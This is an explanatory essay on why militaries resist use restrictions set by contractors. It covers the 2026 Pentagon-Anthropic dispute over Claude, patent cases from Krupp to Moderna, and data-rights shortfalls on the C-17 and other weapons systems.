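# Why militaries resist limits set by contractors on how their systems are used

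## What a military buyer means by unrestricted use

Defence officials often hold that a firm that sells the military a system has no say in how the military uses it. In February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, argued to the head of the AI company Anthropic that Boeing has no say in how the Pentagon uses its planes and that the same should apply to Anthropic's AI model, Claude, according to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*.

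The principle is that once a contractor, meaning any firm that sells goods, software or services to the military under a contract, has delivered a system, only the lawful user decides how it is used. The Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, told Semafor that decisions about AI models in warfare belong to the military, as they do for any other technology or weapon it purchases. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2026) made the same point by comparing the contractor to a mechanic who tunes a fighter jet but is not asked to approve its flight path.

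"Unrestricted use" is a slightly misleading name for what the officials wanted. They asked Anthropic for permission to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", so the law would still apply. They also accepted some safeguards. "We want guardrails," said Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, provided that the firm tuned them for military work, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). The officials rejected restrictions on use, meaning limits that the contractor itself sets on top of the law. Anthropic insisted on two, against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the dispute went to court. A federal appeals court denied the firm's petitions on 25 September 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

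### Four meanings of "restriction"

Arguments about the principle tend to run together four different things.

A car-hire firm may forbid customers to race its cars, even though the cars are capable of it. A similar term in a military contract rules out certain missions or tasks. Michael told Pirate Wires that when he took over the department's AI work, he found 25 pages of terms listing things he could not do, including using Anthropic's AI to plan missile or bomb strikes. Software firms usually put such limits in a usage policy, a published list of permitted and forbidden uses that becomes part of their contracts.

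Unlike limits on use, limits on copying, repair and modification can leave a buyer free to use a product for any purpose. A farmer may own a tractor and plough any field with it, yet be unable to fix it without the dealer's diagnostic software. Similarly, a military service may be able to fly an aircraft anywhere but be unable to ask a rival firm to make a spare part, because it does not hold the drawings. Procurement lawyers treat most of these limits as matters of data rights, which are the government's rights to use, copy, change and share a contractor's technical drawings and software. The written rules are extensive, and the 2026 text on patents, data and copyrights in the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 27* runs to 104 pages.

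Safety conditions are another kind of limit, which the maker says the system needs in order to work safely. Examples are the maximum load of a lift and the maximum takeoff weight of a transport aircraft. They apply whatever the system is being used for. Engineers can find out whether a safety condition is right by testing the machine, which they can't do for a limit on purpose.

The last limit is the contractor's power to stop supplying. An electricity company that cuts off a household prevents it from using electricity without setting any rules about how to use it. An engine maker that declines to sell more spares has a slower version of this power, since the aircraft can keep flying until the parts run out. A contractor can have this power without any clause about use, and can threaten to stop supplying to back up any other limit.

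Some real clauses are hard to place in one of these classes. Anthropic's refusal to allow fully autonomous weapons looks like a limit on the purposes its systems may serve. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the refusal by saying that today's AI models are not reliable enough for the job, and added that such weapons might yet prove critical for national defence. On that account, the clause is closer to a limit on what the system can reliably do, like the load limit on the plate in a lift.

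A contractor can write a limit into the contract or build it into the product, for example as a lock, a filter, or a model trained to refuse certain requests. A contractual limit depends on the user obeying it, while a built-in one works without the user's cooperation, as a governor on a lorry's engine limits its speed. Hegseth's instructions to his department in January 2026 appear to cover both kinds. In the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he told officials to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, reads those words as covering technical safeguards and refusals as well as contract terms (Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*).

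Hegseth's comparison with Boeing is about what the military may use a plane for, not who may repair it. A service that is free to fly a plane on any mission can still have to wait for the manufacturer to supply a part.

### Sale, licence and service

How much of this a contractor can enforce depends a good deal on how the military obtains the system.

When an army buys a truck outright, it owns the truck. The maker can put promises into the contract and sue if the army breaks them, but it can't control the truck and usually has no way of knowing where it went. The US Supreme Court applied a similar principle to patents in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017). Lexmark had sold printer cartridges on condition that customers use them only once. The court held that Lexmark could not enforce that condition through its patents, although it might still have a contract claim against the customers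 who had agreed to it. After a sale, the maker's remaining influence comes mostly from what the buyer still needs, such as spare parts and technical knowledge.

Software makers usually keep ownership of a program and sell customers a licence to use it, which can carry conditions. David DeSanto, who runs the software firm Anaconda, complained that the Pentagon seemed to regard AI as another office program like Excel, which a customer buys and may then use at will (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Excel is also licensed to customers, who do not own it. When a US agency buys software as an ordinary commercial product, the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point. The agency can ask for wider rights, but the vendor has to agree and often wants more money, as Tillipman explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*.

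A licence can be hard for the maker to enforce, because the program may run on the military's own machines, perhaps on a network the maker cannot see. Unless the maker has built in a lock, nothing in the program stops a user from breaking the terms, and the maker may never find out.

A continuing service removes that problem because the contractor never hands the system over. The user sends a request to computers that the contractor runs and gets an answer back, as with web email. Because every request passes through its equipment, the contractor can monitor requests, block some of them, change what it blocks overnight or close the account. Tillipman argues that technical controls of this kind may prevent a forbidden use before it happens, which contract terms cannot do. A lawsuit over the same use would end months or years later. The word "delivered" in the principle fits this arrangement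 badly, because the operator of a cloud service supplies it again with each request, while Boeing hands over an aircraft once.

Many arrangements fall between these types. Claude reached some military users through a platform built by Palantir, a defence software company, and a model maker in that position may have to rely on its contract with the platform company. The government also has powers that an ordinary customer lacks. Under the standard procurement rules, it can end a contract for its own convenience, and a contractor in a dispute must normally keep performing and seek money afterwards. On paper, this gives the contractor less power to stop supplying than it would have with a private customer. The government does not automatically have these powers under an other transaction agreement, a US contract for research, prototypes and some production that lies outside the ordinary rules.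 The two sides negotiate most of the terms of such an agreement, including what happens in a dispute.

### The reasons for the principle

Civilian command is the reason with the most constitutional weight. Voters choose the people who direct the armed forces, but they don't elect a contractor's board. Breaking Defense reported Michael's argument that Congress passes the laws, the president signs them and the agencies write the regulations. He said a company that adds policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" is taking over a decision that belongs to those three, which he called "not democratic". This objection applies even to good restrictions, because it concerns who sets them.

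Officials also worry that a contractor's limits could disrupt an operation already under way. According to Defense One (2026), the Pentagon holds that terms dictated by private companies could create risks or delays for soldiers in the field. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, spoke of "jeopardizing critical military operations" in an Associated Press report carried by ClickOrlando (2026). A commander who plans around a system needs to know beforehand that it will work. If a filter blocks a request during an attack, or the supplier decides that the attack breaches its terms, there may be no time to dispute the decision, and the consequences fall on people who did not write the policy. Michael said he needed a "reliable, steady partner", according to The Republic.

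Secrecy creates a separate difficulty when a contractor limits the purposes its system may be used for. The contractor can judge only the uses it knows about, so the more seriously it enforces the limit, the more it has to learn about plans that the military keeps from most of its own people. A similar problem arose in 2026. According to press reports summarised by the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic asked about the department's use of Claude, and officials then feared that the firm might disapprove of certain uses and try to limit them. The reported fear was of a veto rather than a leak, but any contractor that sets such a limit has some reason to ask how its system is being used.

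Unrestricted use also includes the freedom to change suppliers, because a military that depends on one supplier has little choice but to accept its terms. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) describes defence leaders realising how indispensable Anthropic had become and what losing access would mean. Hegseth's January strategy addresses this problem by requiring AI systems to be built from replaceable components, with interfaces documented well enough for another firm to connect its own product without the main contractor's help. He also wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release. Changing models that quickly is much easier if every supplier grants the same rights of use, because a plan written around one model is then still permitted with the next.

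The remaining reason is administrative. The military buys from thousands of contractors, and a single ship or command network contains the work of many of them. If each attached its own list of forbidden missions, the military would have to check every list before a mission, and the commander could do only what none of them ruled out. A single rule for all contractors avoids this. Hegseth ordered that every contract through which the department obtains AI services include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a system for any lawful purpose regardless of the contractor's usage policy. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, a draft clause for civilian agencies would similarly give the government an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also make contractors answerable for any outside AI providers whose systems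 they use.

### Limits that states set

A military that resists a contractor's limits is still bound by statutes and treaties. In the United States, the Posse Comitatus Act restricts the use of the armed forces in domestic law enforcement, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act governs some of their surveillance. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons, and Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires the states that have joined the protocol to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare. The United States has not ratified the protocol. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* presents this review, alongside procurement, as a way of governing military AI.

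Militaries also write rules for themselves. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, since a commander can exercise that judgment when deciding to deploy the weapon. Rosen points out in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the directive is internal policy rather than statute. The department can change it, though it must tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days.

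A state that exports arms can attach its own conditions. In 2022 Switzerland refused to let Germany send Ukraine Swiss-made ammunition that Germany had bought for the Gepard anti-aircraft gun. To the buyer, this feels much like a contractor's restriction, but the Swiss government was applying its own law and neutrality policy, and the manufacturer could not have waived the refusal.

A statute binds the military whichever firm made the equipment, and changing it takes a vote, whereas a contractor's limit binds only the parties to the contract, covers that firm's product, and lasts until they renegotiate. Michael's objection rests on this difference. The distinction is less clear when a contract repeats a legal rule, because breaking the law then also breaches the contract and gives the contractor a remedy it would not otherwise have had. It is also less clear where few laws apply. Rosen argues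 that companies tried to set limits through usage policies because military AI lacked clear institutional frameworks.

No general statute states the principle that the user, rather than the maker, decides how a system is used. Tillipman writes that the rules on military AI come increasingly from agreements between the government and individual vendors, and in April 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models. Congress has been more active on repair. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), the House and Senate versions of the 2027 defence bill would both make "government purpose rights" the default in contracts. These rights let the government share technical data with other firms for government work, but they have little to do with which missions a contractor may rule out. Hegseth's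 order for an "any lawful use" clause also suggests that the department did not already have this right by law, since it would then have had much less need to write it into contracts.

Some commentators treat a disagreement over terms as a matter of procurement, not principle. On the view set out in Tech Policy Press, the military decides what it wants to buy and companies decide what they are willing to sell. Tillipman takes a similar view in Washington Technology. She writes that contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time, and that whether they can do so in a given case depends on the route of purchase, the type of contract and the negotiated terms. Hegseth, in his remark about Boeing, assumes a different default. No statute settles the matter for every kind of system, so the evidence has to come from particular purchases and lawsuits, the earliest of which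 concerned guns and ship turbines in the years before the First World War.

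## Krupp's field guns and Curtis's turbines: patent owners lose the power to stop military use, 1907 to 1918

In 1907 the German arms maker Krupp asked an American court to stop the US Army from making one of the Army's field guns, claiming that the gun infringed Krupp's patents. A patent lets its owner exclude everyone else from making, using or selling an invention for a limited number of years, but it was unclear how far this right applied against the armed forces. By the summer of 1918 Congress and the Supreme Court had settled that a patent owner could make the government pay for using an invention but could not stop it from doing so.

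### Why patent owners sued officers

British law allowed the Crown to use any patent it had issued. American courts rejected that rule and treated the federal government like any other legal person, as O'Connor recounts in *Taking, Tort, or Crown Right?* (2012). The government therefore needed the owner's permission, but it was much less clear what the owner could do if the government used the patent without it.

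*Schillinger v. United States* (1894) shows the difficulty. John Schillinger had patented a way of laying concrete in separate blocks with tar paper between them. When the Architect of the Capitol invited bids to pave the Capitol grounds in 1875, a group with rights under the patent offered to do the work for 45 cents a square foot. The job went to George Cook, who charged 28½ cents and, the group said, used Schillinger's method. The group sued the United States for about $250,000, the amount they said the government had saved. The Supreme Court held that the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, could not take the case. Nobody can sue the United States without its consent, and Congress had consented to suits over contracts but not over wrongs such as patent infringement. An owner who had invited the government to use an invention could sue on an implied contract,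 but this group had protested against the use.

Justice Harlan dissented. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and he thought this covered patents. He quoted an earlier opinion on inventions that only a government can properly use, such as explosive shells, whose inventors would earn nothing if the government could use them without paying.

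An owner could still sue the officer responsible, but courts would not interfere with things the government already possessed. The owner of a patent on a dry-dock gate therefore failed to stop naval officers from using the gate at the Mare Island yard. An appeal court went further in *Dashiell v. Grosvenor*, a dispute over a naval gun. According to the Supreme Court's account of the case, the appeal court thought an injunction (an order to stop) should be refused because it would prevent a navy yard from making guns for warships.

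### Krupp sues the Chief of Ordnance

Krupp owned three US patents on improvements to guns and gun carriages, two from 1903 and one from 1905. The Army was making a field gun, the Model of 1902, and Krupp believed the gun used its inventions. On 8 June 1907 Krupp sued only William Crozier, who ran the Army's gun-making as Chief of Ordnance.

Krupp first asked for damages, all of Crozier's profits from the guns and an injunction. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Crozier v. Krupp* (1912), the two sides then agreed to narrow the case. Crozier accepted that the Army was making the guns and intended to continue, but did not admit that they infringed. Krupp accepted that Crozier had not personally profited from them and waived all claims to damages and profits. It also dropped its requests for a temporary injunction and a ban on using the guns, but still sought a permanent ban on making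 more.

This bargain kept Krupp's case outside the dry-dock ruling, because a ban on future manufacture would not affect the guns the Army already had. It could also make commercial sense, since an injunction can be worth more than damages. A patent owner who can stop production can demand as much as it would cost the buyer to redesign the weapon, which may be far more than the invention is worth.

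The trial court dismissed the suit, ruling that the real defendant was the United States. In October 1908 the appeal court for the District of Columbia reversed that ruling in *Fried. Krupp Aktiengesellschaft v. Crozier*. It repeated the maxim that "no man is so high that he is above the law" and saw no difference between an officer who takes property for the government and one who takes it for himself. It also adopted a version of the argument about explosive shells, that only the government had a use for these patents, so they would be worthless in the United States if the government could ignore them. A newspaper report of the time, *Uncle Sam Loses in Patent Suit*, took the ruling to mean that the War Department must change the gun's design or pay Krupp.

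The government argued before the Supreme Court that if a court could grant this injunction, it would also have the power "to close every arsenal of the United States". Krupp replied that an officer who takes property unlawfully acts as an individual, and that courts may stop him as they would anyone else.

The Court decided neither point, because Congress had changed the law while the case was under way. Under an Act of 25 June 1910, the owner of a patent that the United States used without a licence "may recover reasonable compensation for such use by suit in the Court of Claims". This provided the remedy that had been missing after *Schillinger*. Chief Justice White, writing on 8 April 1912, held that the Act also let the United States take a licence to use an invention, much as a government can use eminent domain to take land for a road from an unwilling owner if it pays. The United States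 did not have to pay in advance, because the Act provided a reasonably prompt way to settle the sum afterwards. White gave weight to the "grave detriment to the very existence of government" that might follow if someone could interfere with the making of such weapons.

Once the government had a licence, a court had no grounds to forbid the Army's use of the patents. Krupp objected that it had sued three years before the Act, but it had given up all its claims about the past, and its only remaining request concerned guns that the Army had not yet made. The Court ordered the suit dismissed without deciding whether the Model of 1902 infringed the patents. Krupp remained free to seek compensation in the Court of Claims.

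### Turbines for the Navy

Krupp's case was about an Army officer and the guns made under his direction. The Navy also bought ships from private yards and assumed that the same rule protected those yards.

The shipbuilder Cramp had contracted to build two torpedo boat destroyers in 1908 and four more in 1911, to detailed Navy specifications that covered the engines. The Curtis turbine companies sued Cramp for damages and profits, and an appeal court agreed that the engines in the 1908 ships infringed Curtis patents. Cramp had an extra defence for the 1911 ships, whose contracts it had signed after the Act of 1910. It argued that the Act had given the United States a licence to every existing patent, and that a shipyard building for a licensee needed no licence of its own.

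On 4 March 1918, with the country at war, the Supreme Court rejected this defence in *Cramp & Sons Co. v. Curtis Turbine Co.* White again wrote the opinion. Congress had called the statute an act to provide "additional protection for owners of patents", a title that did not fit a law licensing all their patents to the government. The Act also provided payment for use without a licence, which could not occur if the government already had a licence to every patent. White explained *Krupp* as a case about an official exercising public power. A shipbuilder does not become an official by signing a contract with the Navy, and so has no power to take other people's property. Cramp had in any case promised in its contracts to protect the government from patent claims.

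The turbine companies wanted money and had not asked the Court to halt the building of destroyers. But if contractors were ordinary infringers, a patent owner could seek an injunction against them as well as money. This worried the Navy, and on 20 April, less than seven weeks after the decision, Acting Secretary of the Navy Franklin D. Roosevelt wrote to the chairman of the Senate's naval committee to ask for a change in the law. A federal court in Alabama later printed his letter in *Wood v. Atlantic Gulf & Pacific Co.* (1924).

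Roosevelt explained that the department had understood *Krupp* to cover its suppliers. It had bought the patented articles it needed and left payment to be settled by agreement or, failing that, in the Court of Claims. Now manufacturers faced expensive lawsuits and possible injunctions, royalties and punitive damages, and they were "reluctant to take contracts that may bring such severe consequences". He asked Congress to amend the naval spending bill so that the Navy's "vital activities" would not suffer, and said the amendment would also help dissatisfied patent owners obtain just compensation.

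In June the chairman of the House naval committee, Lemuel Padgett, told his colleagues that a patent owner could not get an injunction against the government when it made something itself, but could get one against a private firm doing the same work under a government contract. The amendment would treat both alike. Congress passed it on 1 July 1918.

### "By or for the United States"

The amendment expanded the Act of 1910 from inventions "used by the United States" to those "used or manufactured by or for the United States". The word "for" extended the law to private yards like Cramp's. Congress also replaced the provision that an owner "may recover" compensation with one that the "owner's remedy shall be" a suit against the United States, which left the owner with no claim against the contractor.

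The Supreme Court confirmed this reading in *Richmond Screw Anchor Co. v. United States* (1928), a case about 810 patented cargo beams that contractors had made for the government. It said that Congress had meant to relieve contractors "entirely from liability of every kind" for infringement in such work, so that they would supply what the war required without fear of lawsuits. But the Court also protected the patent owner's right to seek compensation from the government. The company suing had acquired the patent and its infringement claims from someone else, and the government tried to avoid paying by invoking an old statute that voided most transfers of claims against it. Chief Justice Taft refused to apply that statute to these claims. He reasoned that Congress had taken away the owner's right to sue the contractor, and that the 1918 law might be unconstitutional if it gave the owner nothing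 equivalent in return.

Courts and Congress took longer to settle which work counted as "for" the government. In the Alabama case, a dredging firm had used a patented device on a federal project. The judge thought the firm had no protection if it had picked the device for its own convenience, without the government requiring it or knowing about it. In 1942 Congress added a paragraph to clarify the position of contractors and subcontractors, according to the judicial history reprinted in KEI's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*. Their work counts if they do it "for the Government and with the authorization or consent of the Government". This paragraph and the phrase "by or for the United States" are now in 28 USC 1498, *Patent and copyright cases*.

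Lawyers are still arguing over the word "for" in section 1498. In 2020 the Army agreed to buy Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine, eventually paying about $8.2 billion for just over 500 million doses. Two companies with patents on the technology sued Moderna. A trial judge held that section 1498 protected Moderna only for the roughly six million doses that went directly to federal employees, because the other 494 million were for the public. In its *Brief for United States as Amicus Curiae* (2026), the US Department of Justice asks the Federal Circuit, the appeal court for patent cases, to overturn that ruling. The Department warns that injunctions in private lawsuits could disrupt government purchasing, and that contractors may charge more or avoid government work if they face triple damages. ICLE's *Amicus of Former Judges, Former Officials, and Academic Scholars*, a brief with 17 signatories, defends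 the trial judge's narrower reading.

Moderna has settled for $950 million and may owe up to $1.3 billion more if it loses the appeal, according to Bloomberg's *Moderna Vaccine Patent Deal Sets Up High-Stakes Immunity Appeal* (2026). When the court heard the case in November 2026, one judge repeatedly asked why the vaccines were not "for the government", according to Law360's *In Moderna Row, Fed. Circ. Mulls What's 'For The Government'*. The dispute matters much less for weapons, because even on the trial judge's reading, a gun that the Army buys for its own soldiers is for the government.

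### What the owner of an infringing part can get

Suppose a shipyard is building ten frigates for the Navy, each with 20 pumps, and every pump contains a patented valve that the shipyard has no licence to use. In a standard clause of the shipyard's contract, which the Army also used with Moderna, the government "authorizes and consents to all use and manufacture" of patented inventions in the work.

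The patent owner finds out after the third ship has been launched. She can sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims, but she cannot get an injunction against the Navy or the shipyard, or collect damages from the shipyard. She also cannot keep the valve out of frigates by licensing it to the Navy for hospital ships only. If the court finds that her patent is valid, that the valve infringes it and that $3,000 a valve is a fair royalty, she will receive $600,000 for the 200 valves. If she is an independent inventor, or her firm has no more than 500 employees, she may also recover her lawyers' and experts' fees, unless the court finds that the government's position was substantially justified.

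If the contract had no such clause, the government could still consent in another way, as it did in the Moderna case by filing a statement confirming its consent after the lawsuit had begun. But if the shipyard puts the same valve into a ferry for a private operator, section 1498 does not protect the shipyard, and the patent owner can seek an injunction over the ferry. Courts can also draw the line between public and private work in the contractor's favour. In February 2026 the Federal Circuit held AeroVironment immune in a suit over NASA's Mars helicopter and a version of it built for Earth, according to Knobbe Martens' *Scope of Government Contractor Immunity from Patent Infringement Further Defined* (2026).

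The government can benefit from this power without using it, because the prospect of government use can give officials leverage in a negotiation, according to a guide from New York University's Engelberg Center. In 1908, by contrast, the threat of a stoppage had given Krupp the leverage.

### When the military buys from the patent owner

Section 1498 matters most when the government has not bought from the patent owner. If it has, the section is usually unnecessary because the sale has already "exhausted" the patent rights in the article, under the rule from the Lexmark case about printer cartridges.

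Lexmark had tested this rule about as hard as a seller could. It gave customers roughly 20 per cent off in return for their signed promise, and fitted its cartridges with a microchip to prevent refilling. Other firms got round the chip, refilled the cartridges and sold them. In *Impression Products, Inc. v. Lexmark International, Inc.* (2017), Chief Justice Roberts traced the rule to English law's old dislike of conditions that follow goods from one owner to the next. He gave the example of a garage that repairs and resells used cars, which could hardly do business if the makers of thousands of car parts all kept patent rights in them.

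A warplane has many parts too, and the rule protects its buyer in the same way. A manufacturer that sold the Army a gun on condition that soldiers used it only to defend US territory would have to enforce that condition through the contract, not its patents. However, the ruling did not require Lexmark to remove the microchip. Exhaustion removes a legal claim, so a built-in restriction keeps working until somebody defeats it.

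The rule does not apply to licensed software because no sale takes place. Roberts wrote that a patent owner who grants a licence is "exchanging rights, not goods", and so may grant some rights and keep the rest. He was discussing licences to make and sell patented products, but copyright has a similar rule that also depends on the owner having sold a copy. A vendor that only licenses its program can therefore attach conditions that a seller of printer cartridges could not enforce through a patent.

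### How far the precedent goes

Officials who want unrestricted use can find support in these events. Both the Court in 1912 and Congress in 1918 thought it dangerous to let a private owner's legal rights hold up the supply of weapons, and preferred to have the government carry on and pay afterwards. That concern applies to a contractor's veto as much as to an inventor's.

But Krupp had no contract with the Army for these guns, so the Court did not have to consider whether the Army could break one. Krupp also did not object to the Army's plans for the guns, and its infringement claim did not depend on how they were used. In the turbine case, the contractor was on the Navy's side. The amendment that Roosevelt asked for protected contractors from outsiders without taking away anything they had negotiated for themselves.

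The military also needed a statute to get this power. When Cramp tried to infer it from a Navy contract, the Court refused, even in wartime, and the Navy had to go to Congress. The resulting statute requires compensation and covers particular kinds of property. Congress extended it to copyright in 1960, which brings in most software. An owner whose program the government copies without permission can now claim money but cannot get an injunction, as Patry explains in *The U.S. Government and Copyright* (2005). The dispute is then often about the amount. In one recent case over unauthorised copies of software for a military health records project, the Federal Circuit threw out a $12.7 million award, partly because the trial judge had added enhanced damages for wilful infringement, according to Law360's *Fed. Circ. Vacates $12.7M Copyright Award Against Gov't*.

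All of this helps a government that already has the invention, or a copy of the program, and wants to keep using it. Section 1498 takes away an owner's right to refuse permission, but it does not require the owner to do any work. Krupp never had to send an engineer to an American arsenal, and the section would not require a software firm to keep answering requests on its own computers. The Army could do without Krupp's help partly because a patent publicly describes how the invention works. But much of what a manufacturer knows about its products is not in any patent, and permission to make a spare part is of little use to a service that doesn't have the drawings.

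## The C-17 and its drawings: limits on repair and modification that the services accepted

When the US Air Force began buying the C-17, Boeing's large transport aircraft, it did not acquire the data rights needed to overhaul the plane in government workshops, called depots, because it did not think it needed that ability. Federal law requires the armed forces to keep enough repair capacity of their own for a national emergency, and in 2001 the Air Force decided that this had to include work on the C-17. Boeing could not provide the rights because it had never acquired them from the smaller firms that supplied components, and some of those firms refused to help. The maker of the inertial navigation unit, which works out the aircraft's position from its own movements, said that it had adapted the unit from a commercial product and that the repair data were proprietary. It was still refusing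 to hand them over in April 2006, so the Air Force could not set up its own repair line for the unit.

The C-17 is one of seven Army and Air Force systems in *Weapons Acquisition* (2006), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The services had bought all seven without the data rights that they later wanted.

### What the shortages prevented

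The F-22 fighter and the C-130J transport had much the same trouble as the C-17. The Air Force had left some data rights out of the F-22 purchase to make the plane cheaper, and it later had to negotiate for them component by component. It had bought the C-130J as a commercial product, without the rights it needed for depot work or for buying the plane's unique parts competitively. The manufacturer declined to sell those rights when the Air Force asked in 2005. The Air Force then planned about 90 partnerships with the makers of some 300 components, in which its depots would provide the labour and the makers would provide the data, if they agreed to take part.

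In other cases the services could not look for a second supplier. When the Air Force needed new engine coverings for its AWACS radar aircraft, the Pentagon's contract managers advised it to invite competing offers because the original maker's price was not fair and reasonable. The Air Force bought from the original maker anyway, saying it lacked the data to do otherwise. The Army could not seek competing offers for parts of its Stryker armoured vehicles. It also could not ask other firms to make the M4 carbine, because the developer had paid for the 20 per cent of its parts not shared with the older M16 rifle. The Army estimated that an M4 cost about twice as much as an M16, for which it held the rights.

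The Army did not buy the manufacturing data for the armoured Humvee in 1993, when it expected only a few units to use the vehicle for reconnaissance and peacekeeping. Roadside bombs in Iraq then pushed demand from 1,407 vehicles in August 2003 to 8,105 by September 2004. The manufacturer declined to sell the rights, and officials said they could not quickly hire other firms to build more.

Procurement officials call this kind of dependence on a single firm "vendor lock".

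GAO objected that the department's policy did not require programme managers to consider whether they would need technical data later. It did not examine whether the original decisions had been mistaken. A manager who pays for drawings has less to spend on aircraft, and may be guessing about needs that arise 40 years later. GAO recommended that managers assess their long-term need for data before inviting bids, while the firms are still competing and the government's bargaining position is strongest. It also recommended that they consider a priced option, which fixes in the original contract what the government would pay if it wanted the data later. The department agreed.

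### Who paid for the design

The government's rights usually depend on who paid to develop the item. The standard contract clause, *252.227-7013 Rights in Technical Data* (2025), defines three classes of rights in drawings and other technical data. A fourth class, restricted rights, covers software that a firm developed at its own expense for government rather than commercial use.

| Class | Who paid for development | Inside the government | Outside the government |
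|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited rights | Government alone | Any use | Any use, by anyone the government chooses |
| Government purpose rights | Government and contractor | Any use | Work for the US government, including competitive bids, but no commercial use |
| Limited rights (technical data) | Contractor alone | Use, copying and modification, but not manufacture | Only with the contractor's written permission, apart from exceptions such as emergency repair |
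| Restricted rights (software) | Contractor alone | Use on one computer at a time, backup copies and modification | Only for narrow purposes, such as emergency repair or an urgent tactical situation |

Suppose the Army signs a contract in March 2026 for a new pump for an armoured vehicle. Development costs $10 million, of which the Army pays $4 million and the firm pays the rest from its own funds. This counts as mixed funding, so the Army gets government purpose rights, as it would if it had paid $1 million or $9 million. If a rival firm agrees to keep the drawings confidential, the Army can give them to that firm and invite it to make pumps for the Army, but the rival can't use them to make pumps for mining trucks.

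These rights normally last five years from the signing of the contract, after which the government has unlimited rights and can let anybody use the drawings. If the pump takes four years to develop, the firm will have only one year to sell it commercially before the government can let competitors use its drawings, so it has good reason to negotiate a longer period.

Suppose the pump contains a seal that the firm had developed with its own money. Officials should determine who paid for development at the level of the smallest practical part, so the Army has only limited rights in the seal. The rival can make the rest of the pump, but it must buy the seal or design another that fits. The same problem arose on a larger scale with the M4 carbine.

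The government gets unlimited rights to some data no matter who paid, including the dimensions and performance that a replacement part must match and whatever is "necessary for installation, operation, maintenance, or training purposes". The rule excludes detailed manufacturing data, some of which a depot may need to rebuild a component, so the two sides can disagree about where maintenance ends and manufacture begins. The government also receives the data only if the contract requires the firm to deliver them.

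The government's own defence procurement rules prevent the military from simply insisting on wider rights. Under *Subpart 227.71*, officials generally may not require a firm to give up rights in a privately developed item as a condition of winning a contract. They have to negotiate for those rights, and the firm can refuse. For commercial products, the department normally acquires only the data that ordinary customers get, with exceptions that include some repair data.

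### Seventy years of changing policy

The Pentagon adopted its first general policy on contractors' data in 1957. *Proprietary Data in Defense Procurement*, by the Air Force lawyer Munves, explains that the Pentagon promised in the regulation to honour firms' "proprietary data", roughly their manufacturing secrets, and to ask only for what the government needed. Many contracts let firms leave those secrets out of the data they delivered. After five years neither side was satisfied. Firms complained that the government was ignoring their secrets, while the government often received drawings that were incomplete or stamped with doubtful restrictions. By 1965 the regulation had shifted its focus to who had paid for development, according to the court opinion in *Dowty Decoto Inc v. Department of Navy*.

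Congress took up the subject in the 1980s and quickly changed its emphasis, as *Evolution of 10 USC 2320*, a compilation of the law's successive texts from the defence industry association NDIA, shows. The 1984 law told the department to consider the benefits of finding alternative suppliers. It also let officials seek contracts allowing the government to use all the data for its own purposes after a set period of up to seven years. In 1986 Congress gave the government unlimited rights where it had paid for everything, but let contractors restrict disclosure where they had paid for everything. It left cases where both had paid to negotiation, and barred officials from demanding most privately funded data as a condition of a contract. A year later it added that a firm's independent research would not count as federally funded, even though the government often reimburses part of the cost through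 overheads.

Contracting officers were meanwhile learning to use data rights to create competition. The *Technical Data Rights Handbook for Contracting Officers* (Perkowski, 1987) advised them to plan for the data at the start of a programme, and warned that the government had often failed to buy the rights it needed to reorder a system. In 1995 new rules made five years of government purpose rights standard when the government and the contractor had both funded development. That version of the clause was still in force in the 2010 Code of Federal Regulations.

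The department had become less interested in buying data by then. In 2001 its senior acquisition official wrote that performance-based contracts "may obviate the need for data and/or rights". Under such a contract, the military pays a fixed price for a level of performance, such as a certain number of aircraft fit to fly, and leaves the contractor to decide how to achieve it. If the military doesn't plan to do the repairs itself, it has less need for repair data. Under guidance issued later that year, officials were to seek performance requirements instead of detailed design data, and in 2003 the department dropped its rule that managers must provide for long-term access to data. But this approach made it hard for the military to switch to another firm if the contractor did poorly or became too expensive.

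After GAO's 2006 report, Congress included in the defence act for 2007 a requirement to assess long-term data needs. The defence department did not replace its 2001 guidance until April 2025, when it issued a new guidebook on intellectual property. Trope writes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the old guidance favoured acquiring only the rights that were absolutely necessary. A supplement in August 2025 listed "sustainment without contractor dependence or vendor lock" among the possible aims of an AI programme and covered rights to retrain AI models.

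The new policies have not yet solved the old problem, and they help most with future contracts. In September 2025 GAO reported on five major systems, including the F-35 fighter and the Virginia-class submarine, and found that each lacked the rights needed for depot-level work, according to Military Times' *Navy cannibalizing materiel for spare parts, watchdog says* (2025). MeriTalk's *GAO* adds that none of the five had fully met the department's requirements for intellectual property planning. One of them, the Stryker, had also been among the seven systems in 2006.

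### The right to repair

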